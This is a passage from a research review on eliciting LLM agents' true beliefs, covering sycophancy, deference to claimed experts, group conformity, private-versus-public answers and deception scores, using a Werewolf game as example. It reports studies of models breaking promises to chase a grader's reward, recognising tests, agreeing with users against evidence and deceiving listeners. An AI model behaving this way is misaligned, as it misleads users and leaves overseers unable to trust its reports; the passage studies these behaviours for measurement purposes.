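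The wording of the opinion also matters. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 21 wordings on 14 models and about 42,000 factual questions. The most harmful was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was wrong, accuracy fell to 28%, 29 points lower than when no opinion was given. The next most harmful wording attributed the answer to an expert and lowered accuracy by 16 points. The 29-point drop probably overstates sycophancy, because X is a correct answer to the question of what "we think". Opinions that the user was "not very sure" about had the least influence, as they would on a rational listener.

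Challenging an answer the agent has already given is a stronger test. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, collected questions on which two models disagreed and showed one model the other's answer. In one condition, the model acted as a neutral judge and saw both arguments side by side. In the others, the user gave the rival answer in reply to the model's own.

| How the model saw the rival answer | Adopted it | Adopted it after answering correctly |
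|---|---|---|
| Both arguments, as a neutral judge | 43.6% | 31% |
| Full argument, in a user's reply | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Answer only, with a formal request to assess it | 24.1% | 16.4% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 53.8% | 42.5% |
| "The answer should be C." | 84.5% | 75.7% |

These are averages over eight models. The first two rows contain the same arguments, so the extra 12.5 points come from the conversational setting. Seven of the eight models gave way more often in conversation, while GPT-4o mini did so less often (37.6% against 46.1%). The difference between the third and last rows is much larger, although neither includes a reason to prefer C. Some models may have treated "The answer should be C" as an instruction and complied with it, rather than deferring to the user's judgement. Their answers would be equally poor evidence of what they believed.

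These results make it harder to use challenges to test how firmly a model holds a belief. Sturgeon and colleagues found that a model playing a historical character usually gave up the character's false beliefs when asked "Are you sure?" That could mean the beliefs were shallow, but Kim and Khashabi's models often gave up correct answers too. Kim and Khashabi used questions on which models disagreed, so models would presumably give up plain facts less often. A researcher can check this by challenging the same model on statements it almost certainly believes.

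Longer conversations put more pressure on an assistant to agree. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user discuss 38 topics with 13 assistants in Brazilian Portuguese. They called an assistant sycophantic on a topic if it ended up agreeing both with a user who supported a claim and with one who opposed it. The median assistant was sycophantic on 50% of topics when users asked for its opinion, and on 79% when they argued their side without asking for one.

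Even in the direct condition, these users announced their own view at the start and pressed the assistant for five turns, so the 50% figure doesn't describe responses to a neutral question. When the researchers judged a sample of conversations turn by turn, assistants in the direct condition sided with the user 22% of the time after one turn and 71% after five. A single private question to Ada should produce much less agreement than five turns of pressure.

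Some of the agreement in the debates may also have been reasonable, because the users gave facts and examples and the assistants heard only one side. The quality of the arguments mattered. When an assistant already held a position, Claude Opus 4.6 as the user moved it to the opposite one 71% of the time, compared with 59% for two weaker models. When the assistant started out neutral, the gap was smaller, with the strongest user succeeding 84% of the time and the weakest 77%. So weak arguments were enough to produce most of the effect, but the study doesn't show how much of it a rational listener would have resisted.

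The judge may also have raised the 79%. In the debates, it checked whether the assistant conceded the user's arguments, but an assistant can concede an argument without changing its mind. The same ambiguity can inflate persuasion scores. Even so, agreement under pressure is avoidable, since Claude Haiku 4.5 was sycophantic on only 8% of topics in the debates and Kimi K2 on 24%.

### Claimed authority

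Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni (2025), in *PARROT*, tested whether models defer to a supposed expert. They asked 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with a false claim such as "As an experienced physician, I am confident that option B is correct." Final answers matched the false claim 94% of the time for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, 80% for GPT-4, 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4% for GPT-5.

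These rates include cases in which the model had already chosen the wrong option before reading the expert's claim. For GPT-5, that was true of 35 of the 47 matching answers, so it switched to the expert's answer on only 12 of 1,302 questions. GPT-4 switched on 920. The probability it gave the correct option also fell by an average of 0.51, and the probability it gave the expert's option rose by 0.69, so asking such a model for a probability instead of a choice would not have avoided the problem.

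PARROT has no condition in which an ordinary user makes the same claim, so it doesn't show that the expert's authority caused these changes. Other studies suggest that credentials add little. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on small models, changing the user from a beginner to an advanced expert altered the agreement rate by at most 4.4 percentage points. Seo and colleagues found that accuracy differed by at most 2 points between users who did and did not claim expertise. They did find that confident wording matters, and PARROT's experts are always confident. The effect in PARROT probably comes mostly from the confident assertion of an answer.

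GPT-5 followed the expert on 9% of questions about obscure global facts but on none about elementary mathematics. A rational agent would also move further when it was less sure. Evidence that halves the odds of an answer lowers a probability of 50% to 33%, but one of 99% only to 98%. Agents in hidden-role games are usually unsure, so a questioner's opinion will tend to move their answers more than PARROT's averages for factual questions suggest.

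Good results on factual questions may not carry over to contested ones either. GPT-5.4, a later model than the GPT-5 in PARROT, was sycophantic on 55% of the topics that Nogueira and colleagues raised directly and 76% of those they debated. The tests differ in many ways, including conversation length. A question about Ada's suspicion of Ben falls between the two kinds, since it has a right answer that Ada can't look up or derive.

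### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may infer from a question that its answer will be scored, even if the question reveals no opinion. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what it predicts a grader will reward, even where its users or developers want something else.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training and came from different stages of one training run. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Each copy then had to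 promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The early version's rates were 40% and 24%. The leadership always preferred the opposite of what the grader rewarded, so a model that followed the leadership would have shown the reverse pattern. The result comes from a single training run and from coding and honesty tasks, so applying it to questions about belief is an inference.

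If such an agent recognises an experiment, its private answers may reflect what it thinks the experimenter rewards. Suppose Ben, a werewolf, is asked in private whom he suspects. He might confess because he expects a reward for honesty, or name Cleo because he expects one for staying in character. Asking a separate copy doesn't help, because the whole game looks like a test to every copy. Ben may also choose his moves to earn the reward he expects, so his votes could match his answers even if neither was sincere.

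Telling a model that it is being evaluated had little effect in the study by Seo and colleagues. Adding "I will be evaluating your response" gave almost the same accuracy as telling the model that the user always trusts AI expertise. But each of their questions had one correct answer, so the correct answer was also the one that would earn a good evaluation. Mentioning evaluation is more likely to distort answers in settings such as role-play, where an untruthful answer could appear to be the one the grader would reward.

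An experimenter could tell some copies of Ben that the study scores accurate reports and others that it scores convincing acting, then compare their answers. If the answers differ, they depend on what he thinks the experimenter wants. If they match, he may still be trying to please, because a capable model can recognise the announcement as a test. Højmark and colleagues report that in one case GPT-5.5, told that a grader and its users preferred different coding styles, treated the conflict as a test and followed the users. Partly because models can recognise such tests, they put the preferences into training documents.

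### Remedies

Neutral wording is the easiest remedy, and it removes the clearest source of sycophancy because the agent has no stated opinion to agree with. Karpov tested this on agents in a group by asking a private question with and without a hint, but the comparison was too small to show whether the hint mattered.

Telling the agent not to be sycophantic is riskier. *SWAY* found that this instruction made a Llama model agree more, while Claude Haiku and Claude Opus overcorrected and disagreed with the user more than they did without the instruction. A prompt that made the models reason through counterfactuals worked better and left them responsive to real evidence. However, Ada's estimate can change with the reasoning that precedes it, so this prompt may also alter the belief it is supposed to reveal.

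Training is another option, but it can have side effects. Atwell and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B to give probabilities consistent with its own Bayesian calculations. The extra effect of the user's opinion fell from 1.16 to 0.12 in log-odds, but the effect of a third party's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66. In a game full of accusations, following other people's opinions could be worse than favoring the user's. An experimenter who wants to know what the original model believes also can't use a retrained one.

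If a question has to reveal the questioner's opinion, the experimenter can give opposite opinions to separate copies of the agent and average their answers. Suppose one copy of Ada hears that the questioner suspects Ben and gives him a probability of 0.8, or odds of 4:1, while another hears that the questioner trusts him and gives 0.5, or 1:1. If the two hints were equally strong, each moved the odds by a factor of two, and Ada's answer without a hint would be 2:1, or 0.67. The experimenter can check this by asking a third copy without a hint. If it answers 0.5, only the accusation had any effect, and the estimate of 0.67 is too high.

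Nogueira and colleagues used opposing users in this way, though to detect sycophancy rather than to correct for it. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) also varies the user's stance on each item, and repeats its test with neutral and expert prompts to check whether the results depend on the original setting, a chat with a casual friend. Both studies used conversations between one user and one model. In a group, the other players' opinions are part of the evidence, so the experimenter should balance only the opinions the questioner adds.

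Third-person framing can mean two things. The questioner can attribute an opinion to someone else, and Wang and colleagues found that "They believe" produced less agreement than "I believe" in all seven models they tested. The questioner can also ask about the agent in the third person, for example "What would a villager who had seen this game think of Ben?" *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) reworded survey questions for simulated respondents in roughly this way, which brought the answers closer to human data on most items.

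The survey study offers three explanations for its result and can't separate them. The model may be responding less as if it were being evaluated, may no longer be adjusting its answers to agree with the user, or may have stopped playing a character and started predicting how a population would answer. The last possibility is a serious drawback in a game, because asking what a typical villager would think may produce a good estimate of the evidence against Ben without revealing Ada's own view. The simulated respondents also answered separately, so the study gives no evidence about agents who have talked to each other.

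Hiding who asks the question is more promising for most experiments. The game engine can present the question as a form, with no "I" and no reply to Ada's last answer. Kim and Khashabi's comparison supports this indirectly, since their models gave in less often as neutral judges than in conversation, though this was again a test of single models. Experimenters can also re-ask a question with the agent's own messages anonymised. But a form still looks like part of an experiment, so anonymity does little to stop an agent from tailoring its answers to a grader.

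A promise of privacy, such as "No other player will see this answer", addresses a different motive by giving a werewolf less reason to protect its cover. The experimenter will obviously still read the answer, and the results from o3 suggest that some models would care more about that reader than about the other players. The promise may also draw attention to the experiment, or lead the agent to infer that the experimenter expects a secret. None of the one-to-one studies above tested such a promise, so the case for it rests on reasoning about motives. It is simple to test in Werewolf because the engine records every role. The experimenter can ask copies of Ben who the werewolves are, with and without the promise, and count how often each group names Finn.

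## Private answers and public statements in groups

Agents in a group also influence each other, and their public statements and private answers do not always change together. Suppose Ada suspects Ben, but Dan, Eve and Finn all accuse Cleo, and Ada then agrees publicly that Cleo seems suspicious. Social psychologists would call her agreement public compliance if she still names Ben when asked privately, and private acceptance if she now names Cleo.

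The classic evidence on people comes from Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s. Participants compared the lengths of lines after a group of actors had unanimously given a wrong answer. They often repeated the wrong answer in front of the group but mostly kept to their own in private. In 1955 Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished normative influence, where people go along with others to gain acceptance or avoid conflict, from informational influence, where they treat other people's answers as evidence. Serge Moscovici later argued that minorities, unlike majorities, change private judgement more than public behaviour.

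Language models show signs of both normative and informational influence. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) used tasks designed to separate the two and found both in up to five of six models. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), every model tested conformed, and ten peers often had no more effect than five. The models mostly conformed to answers close to their own, which looks more like informational influence, since it takes less evidence to support a plausible answer than a far-fetched one.

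### A false answer repeated in a discussion

Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, tested whether a few agents could spread a false answer through a group. Ten agents, all running on the same model, discussed one factual question for 16 rounds. None, one or three of them were attackers, instructed to argue for a particular false answer. For example, when the question was who wrote *The Kraken Wakes*, the attackers argued for Muriel Spark instead of the true author, John Wyndham. The ordinary agents had simple personas, such as a librarian or an engineer, and were not warned about attackers. Each agent spoke once per round, in random order, and could see the previous five rounds.

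The researchers used six models and 143 questions from three question sets. They kept only questions that a separate model often answered correctly and almost never answered with the attackers' false answer. They privately asked each ordinary agent the question before the discussion and after every round. A judge model labelled each private answer as true, false, mixed or uncertain, and each public message as endorsing, rejecting, hedging on or ignoring the false answer.

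Without attackers, only 0.6% of ordinary agents ended with the false answer. One attacker raised this to 44.8%, and three raised it to 60.5%. Being in a larger group gave little protection on average. When one attacker talked to a single ordinary agent, that agent ended with the false answer 45.6% of the time, compared with 39.3% for agents in a group of ten on the same questions. This difference was not statistically significant, and the effect varied by model. Being in the group protected gpt-oss 120B but made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite more likely to end with the false answer.

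The chat showed much less of this change. With three attackers, ordinary agents gave the false answer privately in 51.6% of the turns that followed an attacker's message, but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. When agents privately gave the false answer, they publicly endorsed it 34% of the time, ignored it 37%, hedged 21% and rejected it 7%. In one discussion of where the painter Jan van de Cappelle was born, an agent called Grace privately gave the attackers' answer, Orchies, both before and after a round, but in the chat only remarked on the discrepancy between Orchies and Amsterdam and asked what might explain it.

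This is the reverse of Asch's pattern and resembles Moscovici's, since the attackers were a minority. But the agents may not have been hiding anything. They had to answer the private question in one sentence, while the chat instructions invited them to compare views and ask follow-up questions. An agent that has accepted an answer has little reason to repeat it after three others have done so. Huang and colleagues point out that agents with the true answer did take sides, rejecting the false one in 61.9% of their turns. This only partly answers the objection, because an agent has more reason to speak when it disagrees with a claim than when it accepts one. Asking every agent to state its current answer in the chat would show how much of the gap comes from the format.

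### Checking the private answers

The first possible problem is timing. An agent's message and private answer might differ only because it spoke early in a round, then heard an attacker and changed its mind. But 87.7% of the false answers given after a round were already false before it. Another check compared the first speaker's message in each round with its private answer from just before, and the last speaker's message with its answer from just after, so that no other message came between the two. These speakers hedged on the claim or ignored it in 54% to 56% of turns with a false private answer, close to the 58% across all turns.

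The judge model is a second possible source of error. A judge from another company relabelled 200 private answers and agreed with the first judge on 87.5% of them, after weighting to match the full set. Correcting for the disagreements lowered the final rate of false answers with three attackers from 60.5% to 57.8%. Huang and colleagues did not run this check on public messages, although these are harder to label. They note that the judge may have missed implicit endorsements, which would make the 19.7% figure too low.

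The private question told agents to use both their own knowledge and the discussion, so an agent might have taken it as a request to summarise what the group had said. An agent that had conceded a point in public might also have repeated the concession in private to be consistent. In their most important check, the researchers tested for both possibilities by rebuilding the agents' contexts from saved transcripts and asking for private answers in three other ways, using a sample of 20 questions for each model and question set.

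| Question, after the last round with three attackers | Agents giving the false answer | False answers to the original question that stayed false |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | 58.8% | |
| What do you yourself believe? | 53.1% | 86.4% |
| The same, with the agent's own messages anonymised | 53.9% | 86.4% |
| What did the group mainly conclude? | 61.5% | 89.6% |

Most agents gave the false answer as their own view, and only 9.1% of false answers became true when the question asked for that view. Hiding which messages were the agent's own made no difference, so a tendency to stay consistent with its earlier messages does not explain the result. Agents could distinguish their own view from the group's, since in 13.7% of cases an agent gave the true answer as its own and said that the group had settled on the false one. The effect of asking for an agent's own view varied by model. It lowered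 the rate of false answers from 70% to 55% for Gemma 4, but only from 74% to 71% for gpt-oss 120B.

The agent could still see the discussion when it answered all of these questions. Without the discussion, almost no agent gave the false answer, so the models had not lost the fact from their weights, and the result applies to the agent together with its context. Changing the answer may sometimes have been reasonable, since several confident colleagues are some evidence about an obscure fact. But the attackers had instructions not to invent sources, and some models switched to the false answer on questions they had previously answered correctly. On one question set, gpt-oss 120B and Tencent's HY3 each answered 85% of the questions correctly beforehand. With three attackers, gpt-oss ended with the false answer on 80% of those questions and HY3 on 25%.

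Ordinary agents may also have helped to spread the false answer. An agent without it had a 9% chance of adopting it in a given round if no other ordinary agent held it, and a 66% chance if at least five did. Part of this rise could come from the questions, because if the true answer was easy to doubt, many agents would adopt the false one whether or not they influenced each other. When the first speaker in a round had privately given the true answer but endorsed the false one, it held the false answer after the round 27.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% when it rejected the false answer. Speaking may have changed these agents' minds, or they may already have been wavering.

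### Public agreement with private opposition

YS (2026) appears to have found the opposite in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*. The study tested for pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately reject a norm but follow it because each thinks the others accept it. In each of 100 scenarios, 20 agents discussed a policy such as phasing out petrol leaf blowers in a neighbourhood. In the instructions, YS gave 16 agents reasons to oppose the policy and four agents reasons to support it. YS also told the opponents that most people seemed to be in favour, and asked them to share their thoughts "while fitting in".

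YS asked the agents for their honest opinions in private, then had eight randomly chosen agents speak in each of two rounds. A program scored their messages by looking for words such as "oppose" and "reasonable". Across eight models, 64% to 94% of opponents conformed in public.

| | YS | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Private view | Opposition written into the instructions | The model's own answer to a factual question |
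| Time of the private question | Before the discussion | Before the discussion and after every round |
| Source of influence | A policy with apparent majority support | One or three agents repeating a false answer |
| Messages counted as going along | Supportive or neutral | Endorsements only |

The last row alone makes a large difference. In Huang and colleagues' data, agents with the true private answer conformed in 2.3% of turns if only endorsing the false answer counts as conformity, but in 38% if anything except rejecting it counts. In YS's study, people who read a sample of GPT-4o-mini's discussions judged 70% of opponents to be conforming, compared with the program's 58%. By that standard, the program did not overcount conformity, but the readers also had to choose between "conform" and "dissent", with no label for a neutral message.

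Nobody asked YS's agents for their own opinion again after the discussion, so the experiment can't rule out that some were persuaded to accept the policy. The title's "no one believes" would be wrong about those agents. The first private answers are also weak evidence of belief, because an agent can repeat an opinion from its instructions without holding it, as Sturgeon and colleagues found with historical personas.

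YS tested whether the agents were just obeying an instruction to conform. It removed the remark about majority support and the request to fit in, and conformity still ranged from 52% to 92%, so the explicit instructions were not the whole cause. But the prompt still presented the opponent's opinion as a private belief, which may itself suggest keeping it private. Neutral messages also still counted as conforming.

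Ghaffarizadeh, Mohaddes and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence of compliance in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, because they asked for public and private views in the same format at every turn. Two agents discussed a decision, such as whether to promote an employee, for five rounds. Before speaking publicly, each agent gave an off-the-record answer that the other would never see. Its private and public answers both had to begin with one of the same two options, so it could not stay neutral. In some runs, the instructions gave the first agent a reason to please the second, such as a debt to a sponsor or a future grant application, without telling it to agree.

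The first agent's private and public answers differed in 40% of turns when it had such a reason, compared with about 3% when it did not. Background that supported the agent's original position did not produce this increase, so adding text to the prompt was not enough to cause a difference. In one case, the agent said off the record that it had sided with the committee to honour its sponsor's influence, although the evidence for promotion "remains insufficient". The rate ranged from 9% for Claude Opus 4.6 to more than 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

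Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues do not assume that the off-the-record answer reveals what an agent really believes. The promise of confidentiality may itself have suggested that a secret was expected. Agents received this promise in every condition, so it can't explain the result alone, but it might in combination with the career pressure. Together with Huang and colleagues' result, the study still suggests that agents can either comply or accept. They tend to comply when their role gives them a position and disagreement has negative consequences, and to accept when others confidently repeat a factual claim.

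### Separating acceptance from compliance and chance

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured both patterns together in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, since both can occur in the same discussion. In their main task, they gave each agent some private clues, and the agents could solve the task only by pooling them. In each round, the researchers identified agents whose last private answer differed from the majority of the public statements they could see, then asked each one for a new public answer and a new private answer in separate calls with the same input.

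An agent that initially disagrees with the majority is said to withhold if it then publicly states the majority's answer, and to internalise that answer if its new private answer matches too. The term "withholding" can mislead, because it includes agents that have sincerely changed their minds. Suppose 100 agents initially disagree with the majority, 40 of them then publicly state its answer, and 30 of those 40 also give it privately. The withholding rate is 40% and the internalisation rate is 75%, but only ten agents are concealing a disagreement.

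The distinction matters for whether a group can recover from a wrong majority. Let *c* be the withholding rate and *a* the internalisation rate. Let *γ* be the net correction rate, which is how much more often agents that encounter dissent move to the right answer than away from it. In the researchers' mathematical model, a small minority with the right answer grows if (1 − *c*)*γ* > *ca*, or equivalently if

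*c* < *γ*/(*γ* + *a*).

With *γ* = 0.2 and *a* = 0.3, the limit is a withholding rate of 40%. If agents never internalised what they said, the limit would be 100%, because every dissenter would keep the right answer in private and could still voice it later. The experiments broadly followed the model on three of four tasks, where discussion helped less the further a group's withholding rate was above its limit.

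Models that reason before answering were less likely than the others to withhold a private disagreement, but more likely to adopt the group's answer privately as well. Forcing agents to state their private answers made discussion more useful only for GPT-4o-mini. The other three models in that test, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, were already giving the same answers in public and in private. A group of agents can therefore sincerely agree on a wrong answer, and making its members more candid will not help.

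Agents sometimes change their answers for reasons unrelated to the group, and these changes can look like influence. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), five GPT-4o agents answered multiple-choice questions, then reconsidered the ones on which they had disagreed. They changed 37% of their answers without seeing each other's answers and 47% after seeing them. The study counts a change as conformity only if an agent kept its answer without seeing its peers' answers but switched to a peer's answer when it saw them. This happened with 29.3% of the answers that agents had kept without peers, and these switches made up 39% of all the changes made after seeing peers' answers.

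This background rate depends on the model and the wording. It was 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74% for Qwen3-Plus. In a separate test, GPT-4o changed 16.7% of its answers when explicitly asked to reconsider and 8.8% when neutrally asked to answer again. Random changes can't explain the false answers in Huang and colleagues' study, because agents in groups without attackers almost never gave them.

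Conformity sometimes corrects errors. Of the 960 answer switches that Hao and colleagues attributed to peers, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

### Mistaken beliefs about what the group thinks

Compliance can also come from a mistaken second-order belief. Ada may go along with accusing Cleo because she thinks everyone else privately suspects Cleo, when nobody does. *Phantom Consensus* (Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 480 scenarios in which four agents had to approve something, block it or send it for review.

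In one scenario, a bank's compliance officer considers a $5 million transfer routed through anonymous digital wallets. The right decision is further review. Each agent first decided alone. It then read comments, supposedly from colleagues, that leaned towards approval without stating a decision, such as a remark that the client had supplied all the required documents. Finally, it gave a public decision and estimated what the others privately thought.

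Reading the comments lowered accuracy in all nine models by 13 to 48 percentage points. In 10% to 47% of scenarios, at least three of the four agents answered correctly on their own, but at most one did after reading them. The agents' estimates of the others' private decisions differed from the recorded majority 56% to 77% of the time.

The measured error shows that misleading comments led the agents to wrong estimates, not that the agents were bad at reading their colleagues. The researchers wrote the comments in advance and scored the estimates against the private decisions of agents who had not made those comments. They also instructed each agent to base its estimate only on the comments. An agent that correctly saw which way the comments leaned would therefore score badly, while one that ignored them and gave its own first decision would often score well, because all four agents ran on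 the same model.

The results also give little evidence that these mistaken estimates caused the bad decisions. Qwen 2.5 7B had the lowest rate of mistaken estimates (56%), but 42% of its decisions moved from the right answer to the one the comments favoured. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 74% and 13%. Nobody asked the agents for a private decision after they read the scripted comments, so the comments may have persuaded them and the "public" decisions may have been sincere.

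Showing agents the others' real private decisions restored the right answer in 62% to 100% of the instances where an agent had lost it. This would be expected if the agents had misjudged the group. But, as Sheshanarayana and colleagues acknowledge, the private decisions were usually right, so they were also good evidence about the case itself.

YS collected second-order beliefs after a live discussion, which avoids the problem of scripted comments. The true share of opponents was 80%, but the average estimates were 66% for GPT-4o-mini, 49% for GPT-4o and 42% for Kimi-K2.7. Underestimates are plausible because the agents had just heard little opposition. However, the standard instructions had already told opponents that most people seemed to support the policy, so the agents may have partly repeated the prompt. The Kimi figures also contain an error, since the average could not be 42% if only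 0.1% of its agents gave an estimate below 50%, as reported.

### Traces of the original answer

Researchers can also look for unstated disagreement in an agent's activations. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) had agents complete statements such as "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is", first alone and then after three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer. To reach "Madrid", a model has to work out "Spain", which nobody in the conversation mentions. The study tests whether an agent's activations still indicate "Spain" when it goes along with peers who say "Rome".

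The researchers used the Jacobian lens, a method that estimates from a model's activations which words it is disposed to produce. They counted how often the unstated link, such as "Spain", ranked among the top 100 words, and subtracted the rate for an unrelated link. Among agents that gave in to the majority, the difference was 85 percentage points for Qwen3.5 4B, 22 for Qwen3.6 27B, 24 for Gemma 4 E4B and 3 for Llama 3.1 8B. When the agents could not see their earlier answer, the difference was at least 25 points in all four models. A model can therefore work out the link again from the question while giving the majority's answer.

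Ni and Zou do not call this a belief. A persuaded agent might still associate the Sagrada Familia with Spain out of familiarity, and on average the activations also pointed to the link behind the peers' answer. Pushing the activations towards the original link restored the original answer in up to 41% of tests with the smaller Qwen model and 19% with the larger one, compared with 8% to 9% for an unrelated link. It had no such effect in Gemma or Llama. Only the Qwen results suggest that agents could still use the information, and Ni and Zou chose the strength of the push after seeing the results.

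A low reading is even harder to interpret. When a coordinator told agents to state a particular answer regardless of what they believed, the link almost disappeared from the activations of three models. These agents had no reason to change their minds or to work out the answer, and either could explain the low reading.

The experiment also shows that letting an agent see its earlier answer can greatly change how often it conforms. Qwen3.5 4B conformed on 8% of questions when it could see its earlier answer and on 89% when it could not. Llama conformed more often when it could see its answer, on 90% of questions compared with 71%. An experimenter who removes old messages to save space may therefore change how readily the agents agree.

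### What a transcript can establish

A transcript shows what each agent said, what it had read beforehand and when the public answers converged. How much this reveals about the agents' beliefs depends on how closely their statements match their private answers in that setting. In Huang and colleagues' groups with three attackers, a rough calculation from the averages suggests that about nine in ten public endorsements of the false answer came from agents that also gave it privately. An endorsement was therefore good evidence that an agent accepted the false answer. But agents also gave the false answer privately in about four in ten of the turns without an endorsement, so staying silent or disagreeing in public was poor evidence that an agent had not accepted it.

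Those proportions don't carry over to other experiments. In Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues' discussions, the first agent's public position matched its off-the-record one about 97% of the time without social pressure and 60% of the time with it. A researcher can't work out such a rate from the public messages, so has to question agents privately in at least a sample of runs.

If every surviving player in a Werewolf game ends the day by accusing Cleo, the transcript shows that the group agreed to accuse her, and perhaps that Finn did so first. It does not show whether the villagers believed Finn, or whether those who changed their accusation would have kept the old one if he had said nothing. To find out, the experimenter can privately ask each player whom they suspect before and after Finn speaks, offering the same list of names as the public vote, and compare the changes with those in copies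 of the players asked twice without hearing the speech.

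## Beliefs in deception benchmarks

If the villagers turn against Cleo after Finn accuses her, questioning them privately before and after the accusation can show that Finn changed their minds. To call the accusation deceptive, the experimenter also has to know what Finn believed when he made it, because a villager who had honestly misread the game could have made the same accusation with the same effect.

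Identifying deception therefore requires two belief measurements. One establishes whether the speaker believed its statement was false, and the other whether the statement moved the listener's beliefs further from the truth. Suppose Ben and Finn are the werewolves, and on the first afternoon Ada gives each of the other five players a 0.4 probability of being a werewolf.

| | Ada moves away from the truth | Ada does not |
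|---|---|---|
| Dishonest speaker | Ben says Finn is a villager, and Ada's probability for Finn falls to 0.2. | Ben says Finn is a villager, but Ada thinks he is covering for a partner and raises Finn to 0.6. |
| Honest speaker | Dan sincerely says Cleo is a werewolf, and Ada's probability for Cleo rises to 0.6. | Dan sincerely says Ben is a werewolf, and Ada's probability for Ben rises to 0.6. |

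Only Ben's successful lie is deception in the full sense. His failed lie still matters to a researcher who wants to know whether a model is willing to lie. Dan's accusation of Cleo is an honest mistake, though it may do the villagers as much harm as a lie would.

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reviews a long philosophical dispute over whether deception has to be intentional, and whether it includes leaving someone with a false belief they already had. A speaker can also mislead by saying something true. For example, Ben might point out that Cleo has hardly spoken, which is true, in the hope that Ada will suspect her. An experimenter who asked only whether Ben believed his statement would class him as honest. To detect this kind of deception, the experimenter has to ask Ben what he expects Ada to conclude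 and whether he believes that conclusion himself.

### Measuring the effect on the listener

Abdulhai and colleagues proposed a score for the listener's side, which they call belief misalignment. It is the growth in the distance between the listener's beliefs and the truth, divided by the number of messages the potential deceiver sent:

belief misalignment = (1/*n*)(Σᵢ |*φ*ᵢ − *e*ᵢ| − Σᵢ |*φ*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ|).

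Here *φ*ᵢ is 1 if fact *i* is true and 0 if it is false, *s*ᵢ and *e*ᵢ are the listener's probabilities for that fact at the start and end, and *n* is the number of messages. Suppose "Ben is a werewolf" is true and "Cleo is a werewolf" is false, so the truth is (1, 0). Ada, the listener, starts at (0.5, 0.5), a distance of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 from the truth. After two messages from Ben she is at (0.2, 0.8), a distance of 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. The distance has grown by 0.6 over two messages, so the score is 0.3 per message.

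The researchers compared this score with four others on conversations between two language models. In one task, a seller tried to persuade a buyer to view a house. In the other three, a nutritionist advised a patient, a charity worker asked for a donation, and two agents bargained over a set of items. Twenty people rated 60 of the conversations for deceptiveness from 1 to 5.

| Score | Correlation with human ratings |
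|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | 0.788 |
| Deceptive regret: how far the listener's beliefs moved, in any direction | 0.738 |
| Share of messages a judge model called deceptive | 0.672 |
| Share of messages a judge model called false | 0.609 |
| Judge model's average rating of deceptiveness | 0.584 |

Deceptive regret has an obvious flaw as a measure of deception. If Ben's two messages had backfired and moved Ada straight to (0.8, 0.2), her regret score would still be 0.3, while belief misalignment would be −0.3. Yet the two scores correlated almost equally well with the human ratings. With 60 dialogues, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.788 is about 0.67 to 0.87, so the ranking of the top scores could easily change in a larger sample.

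The human ratings also don't show that the listener ended up with false beliefs. The raters read conversations between other parties and judged how deceptive each dialogue looked. A separate model estimated the listener's beliefs for the formula from the dialogue and the listener's private instructions. Agreement between this model and the raters shows only that they interpret dialogues similarly. When the listener is an agent, the experimenter can check the model's estimate by asking a copy of the listener what it believes.

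The formula also leaves out the speaker's belief. This matters little in the house task, because the seller's instructions list the true features of the house, so a false claim is unlikely to be an honest mistake. But in Werewolf, Dan's sincere accusation of Cleo could get the same score as Ben's lie. The formula gives zero to a speaker who confirms a false belief the listener already held with certainty.

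Eight models had an average belief misalignment of 0.41 without any instruction to deceive, on scores that the researchers rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The raw score is negative when a conversation leaves the listener better informed, so if the rescaling maps the whole possible range onto 0 to 1, then 0.5 means no change and 0.41 means that listeners ended up slightly closer to the truth on average. The researchers instead read 0.41 as a substantial level of deception. Comparisons between models on the same task are safer. Llama 3.1 70B's score rose from 0.20 to 0.67 after instruction training when it played a house seller, but fell from 0.52 to 0.33 when it played a nutritionist.

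Abdulhai and colleagues then trained a small Llama model as a house seller, rewarding it for low belief misalignment. Its misalignment score fell to 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-trained version, but its task-completion score was also lower, at 0.40 against 0.53. Because the reward depended on a model's estimate of the buyer's beliefs, the seller may partly have learned to write messages that lower the estimated misalignment without making the buyer's beliefs more accurate. Asking the buyers what they believe would show how much of the improvement was real.

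### Impostors who win under suspicion

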